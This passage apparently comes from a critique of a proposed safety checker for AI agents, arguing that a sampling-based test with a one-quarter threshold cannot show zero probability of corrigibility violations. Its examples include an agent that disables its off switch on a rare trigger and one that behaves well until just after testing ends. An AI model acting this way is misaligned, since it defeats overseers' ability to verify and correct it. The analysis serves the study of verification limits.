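The result rules out any single procedure that can check whether every agent is safe over unlimited time. Some agents can still be checked. For example, an agent that only ever prints the time is clearly safe. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to restrict the kinds of agent allowed or accept a limited guarantee.

According to Proposition 5, a checker can efficiently decide whether an agent has zero probability of violating corrigibility within a fixed number of steps, without revealing private data or the agent's inner workings. The checker in the 2025 proof simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to protect privacy, and classifies the agent as safe if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter.

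That procedure doesn't establish the proposition's claim. An agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs will usually pass, although its probability of a violation isn't zero. Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. An agent that disables its switch only if it correctly guesses a random 30-digit number isn't safe by the definition, but no feasible number of simulations would reveal that. Sampling can rule out frequent violations, but only within the period tested, so an agent that behaves well until the step after the test ends will pass every time.
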